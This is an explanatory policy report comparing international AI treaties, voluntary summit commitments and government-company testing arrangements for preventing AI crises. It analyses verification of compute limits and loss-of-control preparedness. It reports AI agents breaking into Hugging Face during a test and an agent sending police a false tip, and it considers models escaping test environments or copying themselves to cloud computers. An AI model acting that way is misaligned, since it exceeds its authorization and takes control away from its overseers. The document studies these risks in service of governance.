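# International AI Safety Agreements and Company-Government Arrangements: Which Is More Likely to Prevent AI Crises

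## What are the three kinds of arrangement, and what would it mean to prevent an AI crisis?

An AI safety agreement is a commitment by states or companies to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do. The three main forms are binding treaties between states, voluntary commitments made jointly by many states or companies, and direct arrangements between one government and the companies that build the models. Advocates of AI safety disagree about which form to rely on. In the Newsweek opinion piece *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argues that limits on AI will fail unless they become a global agreement. The US government has so far preferred to deal with US companies, most visibly in the White House Accord, a voluntary one-page agreement on AI controls and audits that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

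The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them. Many now run as agents, which plan and carry out long series of steps on real computer systems without a person prompting each one.

### Who owes what to whom

A binding treaty is a written agreement in which states take on obligations to each other under international law. If one state breaks the treaty, only the other parties can enforce it. They can demand that the state stop and repair the damage, and after a serious breach they can suspend their own obligations. A treaty normally doesn't bind companies directly, so each state has to pass a law that binds its companies. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is one example of a binding treaty.

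A voluntary multilateral commitment is a public pledge by several states or companies, usually made at a summit, with no legal force. A signatory that breaks its pledge risks little more than embarrassment before the public and the other signatories. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, for instance, sixteen AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, in which they define dangerous capability levels and explain what they will do when a model reaches them.

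A company-government arrangement is a direct understanding between a government and one or more AI companies. The consequences of a breach depend partly on the text, which often specifies none, and partly on the government's other powers over the company, which can be considerable. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. The same department runs the government's voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, so a company thinking of leaving one has to consider the department's other powers as well as the agreement's terms.

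Those testing agreements are the standard example of the type. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, is in charge of them. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Its current name follows a September 2026 presidential order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Much of this is pre-deployment testing,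 which checks a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. Financial Express lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies whose unreleased models the center's scientists examine.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026), CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. There are also independent evaluators, outside organizations that examine a company's models or safety controls. They usually work at the company's invitation, and the Associated Press notes that the big developers can limit their access or do without their evaluations altogether.

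### Incidents, hazards and crises

Governments have spent some years trying to settle what counts as an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, draws the line at actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the OECD's paper on the subject, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four things:

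- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. An AI disaster, the most severe category, disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

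This line is a little awkward for judging safety agreements. If an agent escapes its test environment and looks around another company's servers without damaging anything, that may be only a hazard under the OECD's wording, but a government would want to hear about it early. For this purpose, it is better to define an AI incident more broadly, as an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts without authorization, whatever its scale. By this definition, an agent caused an incident when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, a case the Associated Press mentions.

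It did not cause a crisis. An AI crisis is an incident, or a chain of them, whose harm is severe, spreads across organizations or borders, and exceeds what the developer alone can contain. The third condition distinguishes a crisis from a disaster as the OECD defines it, which exceeds what a society can cope with. Most societies can cope with more than a company can, so a crisis normally begins sooner, while there is still time to avert a disaster.

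Somebody has to decide, on partial information, whether an incident is turning into a crisis. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents. It classed five as needing international coordination, two as warranting an alert, and the other three as needing neither. Incidents ordinarily escalate when they cause severe harm across borders, but a few triggers apply before anyone has confirmed harm: a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have leaked, or the developer has lost control. Existing law mostly applies later. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, a leak of weights becomes a reportable "critical safety incident"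 only once it has led to death, injury or property damage.

Ten incidents picked to cover different kinds of risk cannot be used to estimate how often such criteria fail. But one of the discarded cases is still informative. It concerned military AI targeting and was excluded because the framework defers to existing regulations, which exempt military uses.

### How a crisis could come about

The most familiar route to an AI crisis is misuse, in which someone uses a model to build a pathogen or attack a power grid and the model does what its user wants. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes another form of misuse, an AI-assisted coup that uses automated propaganda, faked recordings of national leaders and cyberattacks on the state at the same time.

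A crisis can also start when AI agents take unauthorized actions that cause harm no person intended. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers usually call the severe cases "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a class of emergency that needs its own response plans.

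Another kind of crisis is escalation between states that misread an event. Wilkinson and colleagues give the case of an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target and sets off an international conflict. They classify this as a malfunction, which accurately describes the machine's failure, but most of the harm would come from the other government's response. A government could respond just as badly to a cyberattack by a runaway agent if it mistook the attack for a hostile state's work. Better testing of models would make such events rarer, but it would not help two governments that are already trying to work out what has happened.

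Some dangers fit none of these routes well. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers that disables the banks and hospitals that depend on them. Gomez and colleagues describe what they call standing conditions, such as the psychological harm that chatbots do to a small share of a very large number of users, with no single event that anyone could report. Safety agreements about frontier models would mostly not address these dangers.

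An arrangement can interrupt the path to a crisis at five points.

1. Testers can find the danger before release.
2. The arrangement can restrain the developer, so that it delays a model, strengthens the safeguards or stops training when a test goes badly.
3. Someone can detect an event and report it to people outside the company.
4. Companies and governments can contain the event by shutting a model down, cutting off its computing power or patching the systems it attacks.
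5. Governments can stop the event from escalating by telling each other quickly what they know.

These functions are worth little on their own. A test that finds a dangerous capability prevents nothing unless someone then holds the model back. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which records the discussions of 36 experts in London in December 2025, notes that incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. It warns that reporting duties without enforcement document incidents faster but don't prevent them. When reporting is purely voluntary, companies also tend to keep quiet about serious harm because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

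Containment may be the hardest function to provide at short notice. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asks who would notice if an unreleased frontier model copied itself to rented cloud computers today, which government agency would be in charge, whom it would have to consult, and what law would let it order the cloud company to switch the machines off. The paper then rates 13 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were rated indispensable, meaning that lacking any one would make the response fail, whereas the biological scenarios depended on only a few. The ratings are the research team's own, with at most two per capability, and the team treats them as tentative. Still, the pattern is plausible, because states have long dealt with epidemics but have never had to regain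 control of escaped software.

### Comparing the chances

Take a crisis that would happen if a given arrangement did not exist. For the arrangement to prevent it, four things have to go right: it must be in force before the crisis comes, it must cover whoever is responsible, the parties must keep it, and keeping it must actually be enough to stop the crisis. This gives a simple way to compare arrangements:

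chance of prevention = (in force in time) × (covers the actor responsible) × (is kept) × (works if kept)

Each factor is a probability conditional on the ones before it. For a treaty, the third factor is the chance that states keep it, given that it has come into force and covers the right actor. This may be quite different from the chance that states keep treaties in general.

The following numbers are invented. They show the arithmetic and carry no evidence about the world.

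| Factor | Binding treaty | Company-government arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| In force in time | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Covers the actor responsible | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Is kept | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Works if kept | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of prevention | 0.038 | 0.081 |

The treaty scores higher on every factor except the first, its chance of coming into force in time, but the product of its factors is less than half the company-government arrangement's 0.081. The treaty's last three factors multiply to 0.378, so the two would be equal if its chance of coming into force in time were 0.081 ÷ 0.378, or about 0.21. Above that, the treaty ranks higher. On these numbers, someone who gives a treaty one chance in ten of coming into force in time should put more hope in the company-government arrangement, while someone who gives it one chance in four should prefer the treaty, even if they agree about everything else. The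 two would also be equal if the company-government arrangement worked only 14 percent of the time when kept, instead of 30 percent.

The conditions matter because the factors affect each other. A treaty may come into force quickly because negotiators removed whatever would have constrained anybody, which lowers the last factor. It may also do so because an earlier disaster frightened governments, in which case they will probably comply better too. Wilkinson and colleagues expect something like the second case. They think binding coordination is close to impossible now, but that an AI crisis could make it briefly possible. Such a treaty would come too late to prevent the first crisis but might prevent the next one.

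How much an arrangement between Washington and the leading American companies can cover depends heavily on how a crisis begins. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. Such an arrangement therefore reaches a large part of frontier development, and Fauchet goes too far when he calls these guardrails symbolic at best unless China and Europe adopt the same ones. An American arrangement could prevent a crisis that begins inside an American laboratory, but it has much less control over models from elsewhere. CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Z.ai had already released it with open weights for anyone to download, and an assessment after release cannot recall the copies. A testing agreement with a company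 also does not cover a crisis that starts when two governments misread an event.

A government can pursue more than one arrangement. If the two in the example succeeded or failed independently, having both would give a chance of success of about 0.116, against 0.081 for the better one alone. Real arrangements are unlikely to be independent, and they can also change each other's factors. Treaty parties could later use testing methods that CAISSI or UK AISI work out with companies to verify each other's compliance. The Korea Times piece expresses hope for a similar sequence, from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules with an international enforcement body. Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty texts drafted in advance so that they are ready when governments are willing to sign, and Chatham House adds that international bodies can prepare crisis protocols within their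 existing mandates without waiting for states to agree.

A voluntary pact can also take some of the pressure off negotiations for a stronger agreement, because it gives a government a reason to say that it has dealt with the problem. The duties that NIST lists for CAISI, the American testing office, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI could supply much of the technical knowledge that a treaty would need, but it could also end up opposing the states that want one.

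## What binding international law on AI exists, and what would a safety treaty require?

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier models. Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, calls this a real peculiarity because states have concluded treaties on other high-risk technologies (Sonntagsblatt, *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*). She argues that human rights law already obliges states to reduce massive risks to life, even when the probability is low or unclear. But this general duty sets no limit on computing power or capabilities, so a government could do very little and still claim to comply. The EU's AI Act is much more specific, but it is EU legislation and does not bind other governments.

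### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2024). The Council, a human rights organization of 46 European states, opened it for signature in Vilnius. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries outside Europe helped draft it, but China did not.

Each party has to adopt or keep measures that make activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Article 16, the part closest to AI safety, requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, including monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each government also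 has to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it does not have to impose one.

Article 16 on its own could support compulsory pre-deployment testing of frontier models, but Article 3 considerably narrows what the convention covers. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a model able to design a pathogen and kept it in-house would therefore probably be outside the convention until it released the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a harder case, because they did so during a test, and a lawyer could argue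 that the convention applies to tests that could cause this kind of interference. Parties do have to exchange information "as appropriate" about significant risks that arise in research, so other governments might still learn of the danger.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine opted for other measures, which could turn out to be strict or require almost nothing.

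Enforcement is light. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done, and it must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The parties meet to discuss problems and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. There are no international inspectors or penalties. A party can withdraw by giving notice, which takes effect three to four months later.

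The convention doesn't bind anyone yet. It enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. While a signatory decides whether to ratify, it is obliged only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. China would have to wait longer because it took no part in the drafting, and such states can be invited to join only after the convention enters into force and only if every party agrees.

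Even if the convention came into force, its exclusions for research and national security would leave much of frontier development uncovered. The parties could still build on it by negotiating a supplement on frontier models, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

### The UN's advisory bodies

The United Nations has two new AI bodies, but neither has binding authority. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance convenes governments to discuss policy. Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026), an opinion piece on the first Dialogue, recounts that Secretary-General António Guterres opened it in Geneva on 6 July 2026 by warning that humanity was running an experiment on its own societies without a plan or consent. In June, the panel had warned of possible catastrophic harm. By September,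 after the Hugging Face attack, the panel was describing current safeguards as "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

The Infobae piece compares this to environmental law, where states agreed on the evidence before they took on obligations. If the comparison holds, the panel may be laying the groundwork for a treaty. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* is less hopeful and groups the panel with summit declarations and other statements of principle that supply "vocabulary without obligation".

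### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer discussing binding rules on one military use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described the history in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg. In 2013, a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, warned that these weapons could target civilians. In 2014, states began discussing them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts particularly inhumane arms.

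That convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the same before the November 2026 conference. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that after a week of talks the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups said that Russia did most of the obstructing that week. Blame is hard to apportion under a consensus rule, because a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet once another has objected.

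Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty, which is discouraging, but it's unclear how much we can infer from this about frontier models. Governments want autonomous weapons and expect to use them against each other. They have no comparable reason to want a company's agents to escape from a test, and the developer's own country may well be the first victim. The consensus rule is also specific to this forum, so states that want an AI treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors, although a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the actors that matter.

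Whether the Geneva talks are a good guide to a civilian AI treaty probably depends on what the treaty would restrict. Requiring countries to share incident reports would take very little away from their armies. A ceiling on how powerful a model anyone may train would restrict armed forces much more, because the same models can plan cyberattacks or analyse intelligence. The Geneva talks are a fairly good guide to a treaty with that kind of ceiling. The Council of Europe's negotiators avoided the problem by leaving defence out, but a treaty on frontier models that did the same would have a large gap, because armed forces could still train models above the ceiling.

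### A complete draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty without such a gap. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, during which people would keep using existing models.

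The draft's central rule limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they take, known as FLOP. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a ceiling that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

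To enforce the limit, the parties would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence services and police would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, data on power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. New chips are easier to track from the factory, since few companies make them. The parties would then gather the chips in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) or their equivalent together outside these facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

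An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, and perhaps half that in a real training run, so 16 of them, the most the cap allows, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in training.

- To reach 10²² operations: 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
- To reach 10²⁴ operations: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

The owner of a small, legal cluster could therefore do an unapproved run of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited range. Someone who secretly linked a hundred such clusters could reach that range in about a week if the slow connections between them didn't delay the run. In practice they would delay it a lot, but the parties would still have to watch for many small clusters working together.

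Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues want the parties to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

A limit on computing is not enough by itself, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Interviews and whistleblowers would help reveal violations.

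The other parties would respond to a breach with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then with sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary they would "disrupt" the forbidden project. That could presumably mean anything from sabotage to force. These threats might work on a small country, but they're hardly credible against the United States or China, and each of these would mainly have to rely on the other's interest in keeping the agreement going.

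The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and can admit other members. Other countries could join the agreement in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that refused might face sanctions. Scher and colleagues insist on wide membership because a pause by only a few countries would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

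Withdrawing from such a treaty would be more dangerous than withdrawing from most others. By the same arithmetic as above, a state with 100,000 H100s on its territory could pass 10²⁴ operations about three hours after expelling the inspectors. Three months' notice, as in the Council of Europe convention, would protect the other parties only if the chips stayed under supervision during those months. The treaty would probably need either a way to make chips unusable when a state withdraws or a requirement to keep a large part of the stock where no single government could seize it.

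### What inspectors could check now

Parts of this system would work with present technology, at least if governments cooperated. Other parts would depend on research that might not succeed.

| Check | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Records and inspections along a short supply chain | Little, while few companies make the chips |
| Finding chips already sold | Sales records, power data, intelligence, inspections | A way to be sure that no hidden stock remains |
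| Telling training from ordinary use | Inspectors with continuous access to the hardware | Reliable tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip |
| Detecting forbidden research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Any technical test |

Training may be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts the model's weights according to the results. The attempts can take up most of the computing in such a run, and on the chips they look much like ordinary use. An inspector might see the difference by examining the software and the data leaving the chips, but probably not with only a meter on the power supply.

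A ban on certain research would be the hardest part of a treaty to verify. Chip factories are large and have few customers, whereas a new training algorithm may fit on a few pages. Inspectors can interview researchers and protect informants, but a government could probably hide a small team for some time. The team would still need chips to make much use of its ideas, so checks on research and checks on chips support each other.

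Scher and colleagues accept that verification could also leak sensitive information, and companies and armies will object to foreign inspectors in their data centres. Vöneky points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. This shows that rival governments can agree to inspections when they share an aim, but they have much less to hide in an Antarctic research station than in a data centre full of frontier models.

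### Arguments over a treaty

Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such efforts are usually slow. "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador at the Geneva weapons talks. Work on the Council of Europe convention began in 2019, according to the Council's own summary, and seven years later the convention had one ratification. A UN expert group on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015, according to the Indian Express piece.

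Vöneky replies that lawyers can turn an agreed aim into watertight rules without much difficulty, but that the political will is missing. If she is right, the long delays mostly result from disagreement, and a serious scare could shorten them. This is convincing about drafting, but even with full agreement, it would take time for parliaments to ratify a treaty and for somebody to recruit inspectors and find the chips. Scher and colleagues plan for this by introducing their system in stages. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, concludes more modestly that since a global agreement could take years, governments should first set up emergency channels such as the one that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026.

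Slowness is less of a problem for the political leaders who want an international agency, because they ask for less at the start. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The President of Finland published it with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls on companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also says UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

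The leaders' call for oversight is cautiously worded. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it doesn't outright suggest a slowdown. An agency that convenes states when a company crosses a threshold would also need a way to know that this had happened. Without a right to inspect, it would have to rely on what the company or its government chose to disclose.

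A bigger difficulty is that several major powers didn't sign. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent at the launch. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US would not accept centralised international control. The United States builds most of the frontier models, and an agency it hasn't joined could set standards but couldn't make anyone there follow them.

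Supporters answer that middle powers have leverage because American companies want access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Aguirre likewise wants countries to use their own laws to immediately exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. This could work fairly well for the release of models, since few companies would give up that many customers, but it's less suited to a model that causes harm before release. The importing countries could also demand audits of a company's internal testing, but if Washington told the company to refuse, some of them would presumably drop the demand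 rather than go without the model.

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Delay makes a ban harder, but so does technical progress after the ban begins. A ban needs something inspectors can measure, and whatever they measure will go out of date. Scher and colleagues believed their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, in November 2025, but warned that later advances could weaken it.

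How quickly this happens depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, an illustrative figure. After about 15 months, a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as many. To hold capabilities constant, the parties would have to divide the ceiling by three every year. After four years the ceiling would be about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which a legal cluster of 16 chips could perform in nine days. To make reaching the ceiling take two years again, as it did originally, the parties would have to lower the cap on unmonitored chips to less than one chip.

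The draft addresses this by letting the parties lower the thresholds without renegotiating the whole agreement, and by limiting research, which is meant to slow algorithmic progress. If the research limits worked perfectly, the thresholds would never need to change. But those limits are the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to verify, and its long-term strength depends on them. An early ban would still gain some years, which may be enough for Miotti's purposes, but it would not be a permanent solution.

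Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) argues for a ban on security grounds. According to the essay, international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. A superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower a state's security institutions, so it would endanger even the country that built it. The essay argues that testing before release and export controls don't solve this, and that research on making AI do what people want is falling far behind the growth in capabilities. If all this is true, no government gains by winning the race to build superintelligence, and each has a selfish reason to join a ban.

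But an effective ban must give somebody great power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would decide how much computing everyone else may use and which research is legal, and their intelligence services would search for violators. Dwan recalls that when the UN negotiated its Global Digital Compact, some governments suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had done. An Executive Council of the United States and China would do little to reassure them. A government could also use the same tools against domestic researchers or companies it disliked for other reasons.

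Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some pathways for authoritarian risk, but they think the current trajectory carries more, because advanced AI would itself allow mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power. The strength of this argument depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. Accepting the inspectors may be reasonable if it is a few years away, but if it is decades away, the risks of control would come long before the benefits. The Indian Express piece suggests a narrower design, with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency only for the most capable systems and ordinary national law for the rest. Admitting more states to the council could also spread power more widely, but each new member with a veto would bring it closer to the consensus rule that has held up the talks in Geneva.

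## What have voluntary commitments made at international summits achieved?

Governments and companies can agree on a summit pledge within months because it needs no ratification or inspectors. Treaties take longer, which is a major drawback. The most demanding pledge so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below thresholds set in advance.

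### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government (2023) announced that at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU had agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them. The signatories accepted no limits on what anyone could build. Four developers also agreed to open their models to pre-deployment testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given UK AISI the promised access by late April 2024.

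A request that British officials made just before the summit probably mattered more. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies. Under a good policy, it said, a company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards weren't in place. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first company policy of this kind to September 2023.

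In Seoul, governments and companies made separate promises. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of the leaders' declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, reports that China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul. Ministers then went further than the leaders, and 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have taken the most important decision, where to set the limits, away from the companies. But when leaders from 20 countries called for control of frontier models in September 2026, they still did not specify any thresholds.

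China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and avoided hard questions about national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The hosts had also begun to shift the focus away from safety. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit, and India followed with an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with more emphasis on economic development and access to the technology.

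The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, has run a parallel effort called the Hiroshima AI Process since 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD runs a scheme for companies to publish reports on how they manage risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, counts filing such a report as a sign of transparency. The reports make companies easier to compare, but a company could report that it has no thresholds and still have taken part in good faith.

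### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight numbered commitments, nearly all of which leave the decisive judgment to the company.

| | The company promises to | The company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When training calls for an assessment |
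| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and check for breaches | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within them | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Continue only if remaining risks stay below the thresholds | Whether they do |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Who can overrule whom |
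| VII | Publish what it is doing, and share more with governments | What is too sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether any do |

The fourth commitment is the one that could prevent a crisis. The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpts, shows how this might work. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, where the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI wrote the levels itself and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

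The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but it allows signatories' approaches to all eight commitments to "evolve in the future" if they explain the changes publicly. A company can therefore weaken its thresholds, publish its reasons, and claim to have kept its word. The text also leaves unclear whether a company's own use of a model counts as deployment. This is a serious gap because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

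### Who published a framework

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their safety policies. By then, four more had joined the original sixteen. The lists in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* can be used to count how many of the twenty published.

| Safety framework | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Already had one before Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) | 8 |
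| Published later in 2025 | NVIDIA | 1 |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
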